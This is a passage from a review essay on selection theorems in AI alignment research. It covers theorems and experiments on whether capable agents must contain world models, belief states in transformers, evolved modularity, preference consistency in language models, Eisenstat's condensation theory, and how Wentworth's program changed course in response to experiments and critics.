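Experiments can show whether real agents meet a selection theorem's assumptions, or whether the structure it predicts also appears in agents that don't. They cannot refute a correctly proved theorem. If a successful agent lacks the predicted structure, it must violate one of the assumptions. Similarly, a triangle on the Earth's surface that joins the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. This doesn't refute Euclid's theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, because the theorem assumes a flat surface.

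Most of the relevant experiments come from outside Wentworth's program. Only one project, on modularity in neural networks, grew directly out of it.

### Agents that cope with changed conditions

A causal model describes what usually occurs together and also what would happen if someone changed something. For example, a falling barometer and a coming storm go together, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Two people who had only watched an untouched barometer could predict the weather equally well, even if one of them believed that the needle caused storms. Their predictions would differ only after someone moved the needle.

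Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to cope with enough changes to it. They assume that the agent does nearly as well as the best possible policy after any of a large set of interventions on the environment. An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff, and the model becomes exact as the agent approaches optimal performance. The agent is told what has changed, which makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told must know at least as much.

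The observer looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp will be on, and wins the same amount for either correct answer. Someone forces the lamp off with probability q and otherwise forces its switch on. If the agent changes its bet from "on" to "off" when q reaches 0.375, forcing the switch on must light the lamp 80% of the time, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the remaining causal links.

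Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, developed their result independently of the selection theorem program, although they cite Wentworth's criticism of the Good Regulator theorem and offer their result as a more precise causal version of that theorem. They illustrated their theorem with an experiment that could not have refuted it. They tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how errors in the recovered model depended on the agent's losses.

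The assumptions are demanding. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in its environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second condition excludes most of what people usually call agents. Richens and Everitt expect that this condition can be removed, and that agents able to handle only a narrower range of interventions would still reveal part of the causal model.

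### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A year later, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covered agents that do affect their environment. These agents have to pursue many goals in one environment whose rules never change. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A world model approximates all these probabilities.

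A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

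|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Their proof is a procedure for finding the estimate. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door works 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this figure by watching only the robot's first move. The observer could proceed as follows:

1. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then open the door on at most k of 100 attempts, or press a red button and then open it on more than k of them.
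2. Note which button it presses.
3. Repeat this for each k from 0 upwards, and find the smallest k at which the robot presses green.
4. Subtract a half from that k and divide by 100.

The robot has to make every attempt properly and cannot influence how many succeed, so pressing a button is in effect placing a bet. At k = 69, the robot has a 45% chance of success if it presses green and a 55% chance if it presses red, so a perfect robot presses red. At k = 70, its chance with green rises to 54%, so it presses green. The observer's estimate is 69.5/100, or 0.695.

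A less reliable robot gives a slightly less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 20%, it may choose the worse option when the two are nearly equal, and it could switch at 69, 70 or 71, so the estimate lies between 0.685 and 0.705. A goal with a hundred attempts has depth 201, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.051, so the guarantee is quite loose here.

The formula implies that even an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate must reveal the door's 70% to within 0.05, if it maintains that rate up to a depth of about 17,000. This is because, for goals this deep, choosing the wrong button leaves almost no chance of success unless k is close to the true number.

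Agents with limited goals can, however, ignore unlikely transitions. If the door opened once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect robot would press green at k = 0, just as it would if the door never opened. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. It has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, and if all actions have the same effects, every action is equally good, whatever those effects are.

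Comparing the two theorems shows that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals. In a fixed environment, an agent could achieve its goals knowing only how often a low barometer and a storm occur together after each action, not which causes which.

### How much the theorem shows about real agents

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Model-free training teaches an agent which actions work without first building a predictor of the environment, and supporters hoped it would avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. The theorem allows for model-free training, but shows that any agent of the required competence it produces will have a policy containing the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish whether the agent uses that information to plan.

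The required competence is also unusual. The goal with the two buttons is close to a quiz about the door, since the robot can choose well only if it knows whether the door opens more than k times in 100, so it is less surprising that its choices reveal the answer. A robot could be very useful in a building and still choose badly between "at most 69" and "more than 69", because its work doesn't depend on the difference.

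A partial reply is that ordinary tasks often involve choosing between two plans with uncertain chances of success. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or look for an engineer. To choose well across a wide range of repairs and engineers, the robot needs some information about how likely each plan is to work. But how much it needs depends on which choices it faces, and the theorem covers only agents that do well on the goals used in the proof.

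The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted orbits well but extrapolated forces badly. It is not a counterexample, because it was not asked to control a planet's motion and those goals therefore do not apply to it.

### The experiment on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried the recovery procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents using a simpler kind of goal, which offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

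To see how these simpler goals work, suppose an action succeeds with probability p = 0.3. One success has a 30% chance, two failures in a row have a 49% chance, three have 34% and four have 24%. A good agent prefers a goal of up to three failures in a row to a goal of one success, but prefers one success to four or more failures. An observer who sees these choices can infer that p lies between (1 − p)⁴ and (1 − p)³, so p is between 0.276 and 0.318. Comparing longer runs narrows the range.

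With goals of up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained for 10,000. Going from 10 to 600 repetitions reduced the error for well-trained agents from 0.066 to 0.031. For the least-trained agents it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because more repetitions reveal an agent's beliefs more precisely but do not correct them.

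These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. According to the paper, the average covers every combination of state, action and outcome. The probabilities of the 20 outcomes add up to 1, so guessing zero for all of them would give an average error of 0.05, and 0.034 would be only a modest improvement. If the average covers only outcomes that can occur, guessing zero would give an average error of at least 0.2, and 0.034 would be a good result.

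A larger limitation is that the agents were model-based, so each one learned an explicit model from its exploration and used it to plan. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model known to be there. It doesn't show that an agent trained without a model acquires one, which is the claim that makes the theorem interesting.

Every agent in the experiment failed completely on some goals at every depth, so none met the theorem's requirement of a limited failure rate on all goals. The procedure still recovered most of the model, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate in the theorem. The requirement was therefore stronger than necessary, at least in this environment.

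The method would be hard to scale up. The small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and each takes several queries to estimate. An environment described by 30 on–off variables has about a billion states, so a single action has about 10¹⁸ transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues hope that future versions will let people extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety. Those versions would have to exploit some regularity in the environment instead of going through its states one by one.

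### Extensions in 2026

Two papers from 2026 prove results under weaker assumptions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) presents his results as selection arguments in Wentworth's sense. He requires only that the agent does well on average over a set of goals, as the agents in the experiment did, and he allows it to choose at random.

His argument treats each choice as a bet, and a low average loss shows that an agent knows which option is better only when one is clearly more likely to succeed. If the better option succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, choosing the worse one loses three quarters of the success the better one offers. An agent that loses only 3% on average in such cases can therefore choose wrongly at most 4% of the time. If the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, a wrong choice loses about 4%, so an agent with the same average loss could choose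 wrongly three times out of four.

In the 2025 theorem, sufficiently deep goals make the error as small as one likes. Under Nayebi's weaker assumption, an average loss of 2% allows an error of about 0.02 no matter how deep the goals are, because the agent's failures might all concern the same few transitions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices, but still requires the agent to do well on every goal in the set. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between the two buttons always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices carry no information. Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail Research, also shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough. The original goal with 100 attempts needs a separate sequence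 for every possible order of successes and failures, about 10³⁰ in total. For agents that do not choose at random, the error with the simpler goals shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of 2025.

Cifuentes's most surprising theorem is about agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. He proves that his result for random choices holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He admits that this is counterintuitive, and his explanation weakens the result. The goals refer to the real states and set no time limit, so an agent can do as well as possible by making its first choice and then wandering at random until it has visited the right state often enough. It can achieve a goal without knowing it. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent would not have to know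 the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

Nayebi approaches the same case through memory. If two histories look identical now but imply clearly different chances of passing some later test, an agent that does well on such tests must distinguish them in its memory. This resembles the Gooder Regulator theorem, but the agent need not be optimal. He also proves that two agents whose losses approach zero, and whose memories contain nothing unnecessary, end up making the same distinctions, though they may label them differently. This is the kind of convergence theorem Wentworth hoped to find, for agents that face the same tests.

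Nayebi states that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. The choice of goals is therefore the main empirical question. To test whether ordinary training selects for world models, researchers would have to train agents without an explicit model on realistic tasks, measure how well they do on the goals in the theorems, and report both the competence and the recovered model. The theorems guarantee that a world model can be recovered from agents that are competent at those goals, but it is uncertain whether training on realistic tasks produces that competence.

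### Belief states inside a transformer

Researchers can also look for a world model in a network's activations. Richens and Everitt describe a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

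*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a more exact test, in which researchers used a theory of optimal prediction to work out what should be inside a network before they looked. Their work arose independently of the selection theorem program.

Consider a machine with three hidden states that prints one letter at a time, A, B or C. Each state favours a different letter, and the machine moves between states as it prints. Someone who sees only the letters can predict the next one best by keeping track of how likely the machine is to be in each state. Call these probabilities b₁, b₂ and b₃. If a machine in state i has a probability T(x)ᵢⱼ of printing the letter x and moving to state j, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after seeing x:

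new bⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢT(x)ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢT(x)ᵢₖ.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each new letter moves the point according to a fixed rule. Starting from the centre, the point can be in three places after one letter, nine after two and 27 after three. For some machines these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Anyone who knows the machine's rules can draw the fractal in advance.

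The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the output of a machine of this type called Mess3. They recorded the activations in the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at every position in every input. They then looked for a linear projection onto a plane, where two weighted sums of the activations give the coordinates of each point. The projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when the network's predictions were better.

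This experiment could easily have failed, because the network never saw the hidden states and could have stored its beliefs in a complicated code that no weighted sum would reveal. The researchers had specified the pattern in detail, so they had little freedom to count some other shape as a success. Of the experiments described here, this is the strongest test of a prediction stated in advance. It tested whether training brings a real network close to the optimal predictor and stores the beliefs in a simple form, not whether Bayes' rule is correct.

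However, part of the result was nearly guaranteed. When a machine has three states and each favours a different letter, the belief can usually be calculated from the probabilities of the next letter alone, so any network that predicts the next letter accurately must contain the belief in some form. The discovery is that this form is simple and linear, which goes beyond the Gooder Regulator theorem because the theorem does not specify the encoding. A harder test would use a machine in which two different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next letter but different probabilities for later ones. A network scored on its next prediction might still need to distinguish those beliefs to predict later letters.

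The other limitation is size. The experimenters know the right beliefs exactly when there are only three hidden states, but nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English. Researchers therefore have no predicted shape to compare with what they find in a large language model.

### Modularity under changing goals

Living things have many parts that work almost independently. A protein subunit often keeps its function when biologists attach it to another protein, and changing a few genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. Computer programs that simulate evolution usually produce tangled designs with no such parts. Wentworth discussed this contrast in *Evolution of Modularity*, which drew on earlier experiments by biologists. If natural evolution selects for modularity and simulated evolution does not, some feature of natural environments should account for the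 difference.

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that modularity evolves because of the way goals change. They evolved networks, including logic circuits, while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. Modular networks appeared without any direct reward for modularity.

A small circuit shows why this could happen. Suppose it has four inputs and must signal when the first two differ and the last two also differ. The goal then changes to signaling when either pair differs. A modular circuit, with one part for each pair and a final part that combines their outputs, can switch goals by changing only the final part. A tangled circuit might meet the first goal just as well, but it would need many changes to meet the second. If the goal keeps switching, descendants of the modular circuit recover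 sooner after each switch.

In Kashtan and Alon's interpretation, the population seemed to move, over many changes of goal, to a region of possible networks where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and the networks there were modular. In this account, selection favours designs that are easy to change, even if they are no better at any single goal. Most theorems about optimal agents would not capture this, because they compare agents on a fixed task.

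The simulations could have refuted the proposal, since the networks might have stayed non-modular. They show that changing goals can be enough to produce modularity in small evolved networks, but they don't show that changing goals produced the modularity of living things. Biologists have other explanations for that, including ones in which modules are a by-product of how biological networks grow, with no selection for modularity.

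In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research program for people entering the field, set out to develop this into a selection theorem, with Wentworth as mentor. They published their work as *Selection Theorems: Modularity* and continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. They wanted to know how to measure modularity and what selects for it in learned systems. This mattered for alignment because if an AI system kept its goals in a separate module, people might be able to find and change those goals without disturbing the rest of the system.

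In a discussion with a reader, one team member also considered a rival explanation for modularity, that independent parts are easier to train than a whole network at once and larger networks have more room for such parts. If so, the tiny networks of 2005 should not be modular, but animals and modern networks with billions of parameters should be, whether or not their goals change. Researchers could test this by training networks of different sizes on one fixed task. If modularity increased with size, changing goals would not be necessary for it.

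The five posts in *Selection Theorems: Modularity* include a review of the biological theories, a search for a good definition of modularity, and a list of ten experiments that the team wanted readers to run. The last post covers broad optima and how their breadth depends on the features a network uses. Defining modularity is a serious difficulty. Kashtan and Alon could measure it by counting connections within and between groups of components, but most layers of a modern network connect every unit to every unit in the next. Two researchers using different measures could disagree about whether the same network is modular, and an experiment could then support either explanation.

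A theorem in Nayebi's 2026 paper shows that if an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, doing well on them selects for memory that is modular in the information it carries. The theorem does not imply that the agent has separate groups of units that someone could remove or edit, which the safety application requires. The result also depends on tests that already come in blocks, much as the modularity of Kashtan and Alon's circuits depended on goals with shared parts.

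### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Coherence theorems associate consistent preferences with agents that avoid dominated strategies. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models have such preferences or merely repeat opinions from their training data. The researchers gave the models many choices between outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. More capable models gave more consistent answers. This research is also separate from the selection theorem program.

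Consistency is a demanding standard when there are many outcomes. With three outcomes there are three pairs to compare, and random answers would avoid circular preferences three times out of four. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random answers would fit a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts. The researchers also examined whether a model values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model that assigns 10 to one outcome and 0 to another should assign 5 to a coin toss between them. A consistent ranking does not guarantee this.

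The experiment could therefore have given a negative result, but that would not have counted against any coherence theorem. Those theorems show that an agent with circular preferences can lose something it values, whereas a language model loses nothing by giving circular answers to a questionnaire. The positive result also does not show that selection against exploitable preferences was at work, because no one was exploiting the models' preferences to take money from them during training. The models could have become more consistent by learning to imitate consistent people, or by getting better at understanding the questions.

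The evidence on consistency is also mixed. Richens and colleagues write that current agents do not satisfy the standard axioms of rationality, citing 2024 work by Raman and colleagues. The axioms allow no exceptions, so a model can violate them even if a utility function accounts for most of its choices. It could also become steadily more consistent and still violate them regularly.

The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the experimenter asks every question in both orders and averages the answers, the model will appear exactly indifferent between all outcomes. A utility function that gives everything the same value fits those averages perfectly, although the model has expressed no preferences. Richens and colleagues make the related point that theorems which assign beliefs and utilities to an agent based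 on its behaviour may be able to assign both even to an agent that acts purely at random.

A questionnaire with only two answers also cannot detect the preferential gaps in Thornley's argument, because the model has to choose even if it has no preference. Researchers could test for gaps, and so for completeness, by adding a small bonus to each option in turn, like the extra dollar in his example, and checking whether the bonus determines the choice.

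To test the selection claim, researchers would need to vary the selection pressure. They could train some models in an environment where traders exploit circular preferences and others in the same environment without traders, then compare how consistently the models choose between outcomes that never appeared in training. If the models trained with traders were no more consistent, this would be evidence that the losses were too rare or too small to matter, or that training could not find the better strategy.

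## Comparing progress with and without experiments

Wentworth wanted experiments so that he would find his mistakes faster. One way to judge whether he did is to list the main occasions when he and his collaborators changed course and identify the cause of each change. In the table, "flaw in the theory" means that a theorist found a failed proof or an unsuitable definition without help from an outside critic or an experiment.

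| When | Change of course | Kind of cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some years before 2023 | Wentworth becomes surer that a theory of agents needs a theory of abstraction | Experiment | Equations for how *E. coli* steers gave wildly unstable answers |
| 2021 | He extends the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem | Experiment | A simulated network of 50,000 variables had short summaries |
| 2021 | He drops linear approximation | Flaw in the theory | The method could not handle chaos |
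| 2021 | He repairs the Good Regulator theorem | Flaw in the theory | The old definition of a model included a constant response |
| 2022 | He starts work on redundancy | Flaw in the theory | The Telephone Theorem depended on a choice of layers |
| 2022 | A team he mentors studies modularity | Experiment by others | Evolved circuits became modular when their goals kept changing |
| 2022–23 | He turns from infinite limits to finite approximations | Outside critics, at least in part | Soares, then Chan, Lang and Jenner, objected to the limits |
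| By 2023 | He revises a claim about markets | Outside critic | Soares reduced the claim to a case with two traders |
| 2023 | He gives up a result on exponential families | Flaw in the theory | He decided that his own proof was wrong |
| By the end of 2023 | He looks to singular learning theory instead of selection theorems | Change of interest | He came to think it had the better conceptual picture |
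| 2024 | He and Lorell stop work on the image editor | Experiment | The editor did not work very well |
| 2025 | They replace one measure of error with another | Outside critics | Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample |
| 2025 | They look beyond natural latents for the next major idea | Change of interest | They thought the theory could take them only a little further |

Experiments caused four of the thirteen changes, mostly changes in what people worked on. The simulated network and the evolved circuits led to new projects, the image editor ended one, and the *E. coli* calculation strengthened a view that Wentworth already held. When he withdrew or corrected a specific claim, it was because of a failed proof or an outside critic. None of the thirteen changes seems to have affected anyone's confidence that the world has natural abstractions.

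Proof and criticism were quick in some cases and slow in others. Gillen and Harwood showed that the resampling theorem was false about two months after its publication, and Soares changed Wentworth's mind about markets in one conversation. The move to finite approximations took much longer. Soares had raised the problem most of a year before Chan, Lang and Jenner did. When they published, Wentworth replied that it had been a major focus of his for a couple of months. The image editor took three or four months to make, and its makers learned little from it.

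The count probably understates the value of experiments. Wentworth did not publish all of his, and researchers may never write up an idea that a small program rules out within days. Experiments are also hard to separate from criticism. Gillen and Harwood found their counterexample with a computer search. The search tested a theorem rather than the physical world, but it gave the fast, clear negative result that Wentworth had hoped to get from experiments.

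### Condensation

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory of concepts called condensation. Like the work on natural latents, it is about when two observers must arrive at the same concepts, but Eisenstat used only definitions and proofs.

In *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains the theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Shannon's theory of compression instead minimises the total amount of text, and the result may be unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski calls the property Eisenstat wants "local relevance", meaning that a typical question needs only a small part of the information.

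Suppose visitors ask about two pieces of a gear. Either piece reveals the gear's position, which carries 3 bits, and each piece also has its own colour, which carries 1 bit. A full answer about one piece therefore needs 4 bits, and a full answer about both needs 5. The desk could organise its notebooks in several ways:

- With everything in one notebook, the clerk fetches 5 bits for any question, even one about a single piece.
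- With a separate notebook for each piece, the clerk fetches 4 bits for one piece but 8 for both, because the position is in both notebooks.
- With one notebook for the position and one for each colour, the clerk fetches 4 bits for either piece and 5 for both, which is the minimum every time.

The first and last schemes both store 5 bits in total, so compression doesn't distinguish between them. Condensation favours the last, which has a separate notebook for the gear's position.

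In the formal version, X₁, …, Xₙ are the answers and Λ_B is the notebook tagged with exactly the questions in the set B. A clerk who fetches a notebook always has the more widely tagged ones above it too, and can use them to decode it. The cost of answering a set of questions A is therefore

cost(A) = Σ H(Λ_B | all notebooks whose tags include B and more) ≥ H(X_A),

where the sum runs over every notebook tagged with at least one question in A, and H(X_A) is the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every set A. This requires two things. Each answer must be enough to determine the contents of every notebook tagged with its question, and the notebooks must be independent of one another except through the more widely tagged ones. These conditions closely resemble redundancy and mediation.

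Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same answers and each set of questions, the notebook with those tags and all the notebooks above it together contain the same information in both systems. *Elementary condensation* summarizes this as the claim that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data.

The desks' collections of notebooks agree as a whole, but individual notebooks may not. Suppose the staff at each desk also answer questions about the gear's housing, and anyone can tell whether the machine is hot or cold from the housing or from either piece of the gear. The staff at one desk number the gear's positions from the top. The staff at another number them from the top when the machine is cold and from the bottom when it is hot. Nobody can convert one desk's position notebook into the other's without knowing the temperature. But a clerk who fetches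 the position notebook always fetches the temperature notebook too, and together the two notebooks from one desk match the two from the other.

### How condensation compares with natural latents

*A summary of condensation* works out how the two theories are related. Any natural latent gives a condensation in which one notebook, with every tag, holds the latent, and each part has its own notebook for whatever remains of it. This conversion doubles the possible error. In the other direction, combining every notebook that is relevant to at least two of a chosen set of parts gives a weak natural latent. All but one of those parts are enough to recover it, though a single part may not be. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case of Eisenstat's theorem in which the parts share only one notebook.

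Condensation can therefore describe concepts at several levels. The same post gives the example of 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups. A good condensation has a notebook for the shape, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones does badly, because answering a question about the last point requires all the information used to generate the other 35. Even the good condensation is imperfect, since one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

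Condensation narrows a gap in the theory of natural latents, which does not explain why people treat a gear's speed and its temperature as separate concepts. If the temperature also matters for the housing and the speed does not, condensation stores them separately. Wentworth and Lorell can separate some concepts similarly, by looking for components that are natural over different physical chunks. But if two quantities matter for exactly the same questions, condensation combines them too.

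Another advantage is that condensation gives every scheme a score, so it can compare imperfect ones even where no natural latent exists.

The theories also share some weaknesses. Demski prefers to think of the X variables as questions someone cares about, because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. Two observers with different questions therefore aren't guaranteed to agree. The theories also ignore how much mental work the clerks must do, so a notebook could be in a code that takes a century to break.

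Condensation is good evidence that a theorist can reach a result of this kind without experiments. It doesn't allow a fair comparison of speed, because natural latents were already public, Eisenstat acknowledges the similarity in his paper, and we have no record of how long he spent on it. Neither theory's theorems establish that trained networks organise information this way. The *Natural abstractions* entry in an online survey of AI safety lists condensation alongside factored space models, a formal approach to causality between levels of abstraction developed by Garrabrant, Lang, Eisenstat and others.

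### Wentworth's case for theory first

Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that engineering usually works well in exactly the fields that already have a solid theory. He thinks trial and error achieves much less unless theory has first narrowed down what to try.

He also thinks an experimenter without the right theory tends to measure the wrong thing. *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives the example of a device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, but an adversary extracts the secrets anyway. Suppose the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device emits a pulse unless the signal is 0. The correlation is zero because a pulse is as likely with −1 as with 1, yet the pulse reveals 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. Measuring mutual information would have caught the leak.

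Wentworth makes the same complaint about interpretability. He says researchers choose neurons or directions as the units of a network because these are easy to measure, and when the resulting description is hopelessly complicated, they conclude that the network itself is hopelessly complicated. He adds that feedback from experiments mostly shows researchers that they chose bad units, without showing them which units would be better.

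Several events fit his argument. The image editor failed without showing what was wrong, and the *E. coli* calculation showed that his definition was missing something but not what was missing. The experiment that found belief states in a transformer succeeded because theory had predicted their shape. But in two other cases the experiment came first. The simulated network suggested a theorem that came later, and Kashtan and Alon evolved their circuits before anyone tried to turn the result into a selection theorem.

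Neural networks are an awkward case for Wentworth, because engineers improved them largely by trial and error. In his view, researchers failed when they wrote their own concepts into AI systems and succeeded when they let the systems learn better ones through training, which people still can't see. This view explains why he wants a theory of those concepts, but it also implies that trial and error produced the systems.

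His own description of good research also includes more experiments than his record does. He writes that if he had wanted to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940, he would have built prototypes quickly, measured everything he could and investigated every strange result, but little in the table resembles this.

### What the critics objected to

Soares had hoped for a theory of natural abstractions while at MIRI, and spent much of a 36-hour journey questioning Wentworth about his. In a 2023 review, he liked Wentworth's intuitions and was enthusiastic about the direction overall, but called the technical ideas oversold and thought the theorems did not support the claims Wentworth made for them.

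One of those claims was that a market may pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so each misses a net gain of $2. Soares pointed out that two capable traders would accept both offers, or agree in advance to share the proceeds. Wentworth's later argument in *Why Not Subagents?* relies on the same kind of advance agreement.

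Soares also objected that a theorem about redundancy required infinitely many variables, whereas the world contains only finitely many windows from which to learn the concept "window". He argued that the work on exponential families assumed what most needed explaining, because even if distant parts of the world share only a little information, a short summary of one's observations may not capture it.

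Suppose a lighthouse stands a known distance from a straight coast and sends flashes in random directions, and detectors record where they land. The only unknown is the lighthouse's position along the coast, a single number, but no short summary of the landing points preserves everything they reveal about it, so an observer has to keep the whole list. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap, and said he had kept confusing having few unknowns with having a short summary.

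The table largely supports Soares. His objections account for one change and part of another, and the false theorem of 2025 shows that Wentworth and Lorell could still be too confident in a proof. The finite bounds for natural latents have since resolved one of his main complaints. However, he asked for better theorems and small worked examples, not more experiments.

The commenter who compared Wentworth and Lorell to Bacon's Aristotelians made the opposite complaint, that the two generalise too soon. This commenter wanted them to study particular words closely, then groups of similar words, and only then look for a general theory. Another commenter thought asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy, since many different ideas go into both.

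A single concept can expose a gap. A reader of *Natural Abstractions* asked how redundancy could account for the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, you can't tell from any one of them that there are three things. Wentworth also learned more from the *E. coli* calculation, a close study of one real system, than from the much larger image project. But the table contains no case in which someone built a theory up slowly from many concepts, so we have no evidence that this would be faster. The first commenter had tried studying language this way but stopped after five months, and admitted to not having followed Wentworth's work in detail since the summer of 2024.

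Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group that applies learning theory to alignment, called for learning theory in her review of *Natural Abstractions* because she saw the hypothesis as a claim about what minds learn. She has conjectured that two agents in the same universe with similar information will come to believe in the same world, but noted that this would not be enough for natural abstractions, because the agents could still represent that world in different ways.

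The commenter who pointed out that real training moves in small steps also estimated how much this matters. If a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until all of them are in place, training time is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn it in useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, the time is exponential only in 50. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but gave a known example of the hard case: learning a parity, which is whether an odd number of switches in some unknown subset are on. Since a parity can be a natural latent, the theory includes concepts that ordinary training has almost no chance of finding.

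Nothing in the table came from a result about learning, which supports Kosoy's view that the program had neglected learning. Wentworth's turn to singular learning theory moves in the direction she recommended.

A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* liked the post but had seen little research on selection theorems in the two years or so after it appeared, and suggested that the subject might still be too hard for the field. This was a fair description of Wentworth's own program, which produced little besides the modularity project before he moved on. It is less accurate now because of later theorems on world models, though most of those came from outside the program.

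### Other explanations for the difference

So few people work on these programs that one unusually good or unlucky researcher could account for much of the difference between methods. The online survey estimates that natural abstractions has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, and it names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Eisenstat. Eisenstat worked without experiments, so even this small group did not all use the same method.

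Wentworth's programs have also had less time than MIRI's to produce results or failures. MIRI made technical research its main work in 2013 and published logical induction three years later. Wentworth had natural latents about four years after he began working on abstraction. The pace looks similar, but this compares only one success from each program, and MIRI had more staff.

Researchers after 2020 had far better networks to study. Nobody at MIRI in 2014 could have compared dozens of large vision and language models, or translated between modern text embeddings. So some of today's evidence about shared concepts would exist whichever method alignment theorists had preferred.

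People who did not use Wentworth's theory ran most of the informative experiments, so their results can't count as benefits of his decision to combine theory with experiment. The work on belief states, however, shows that the combination can succeed.
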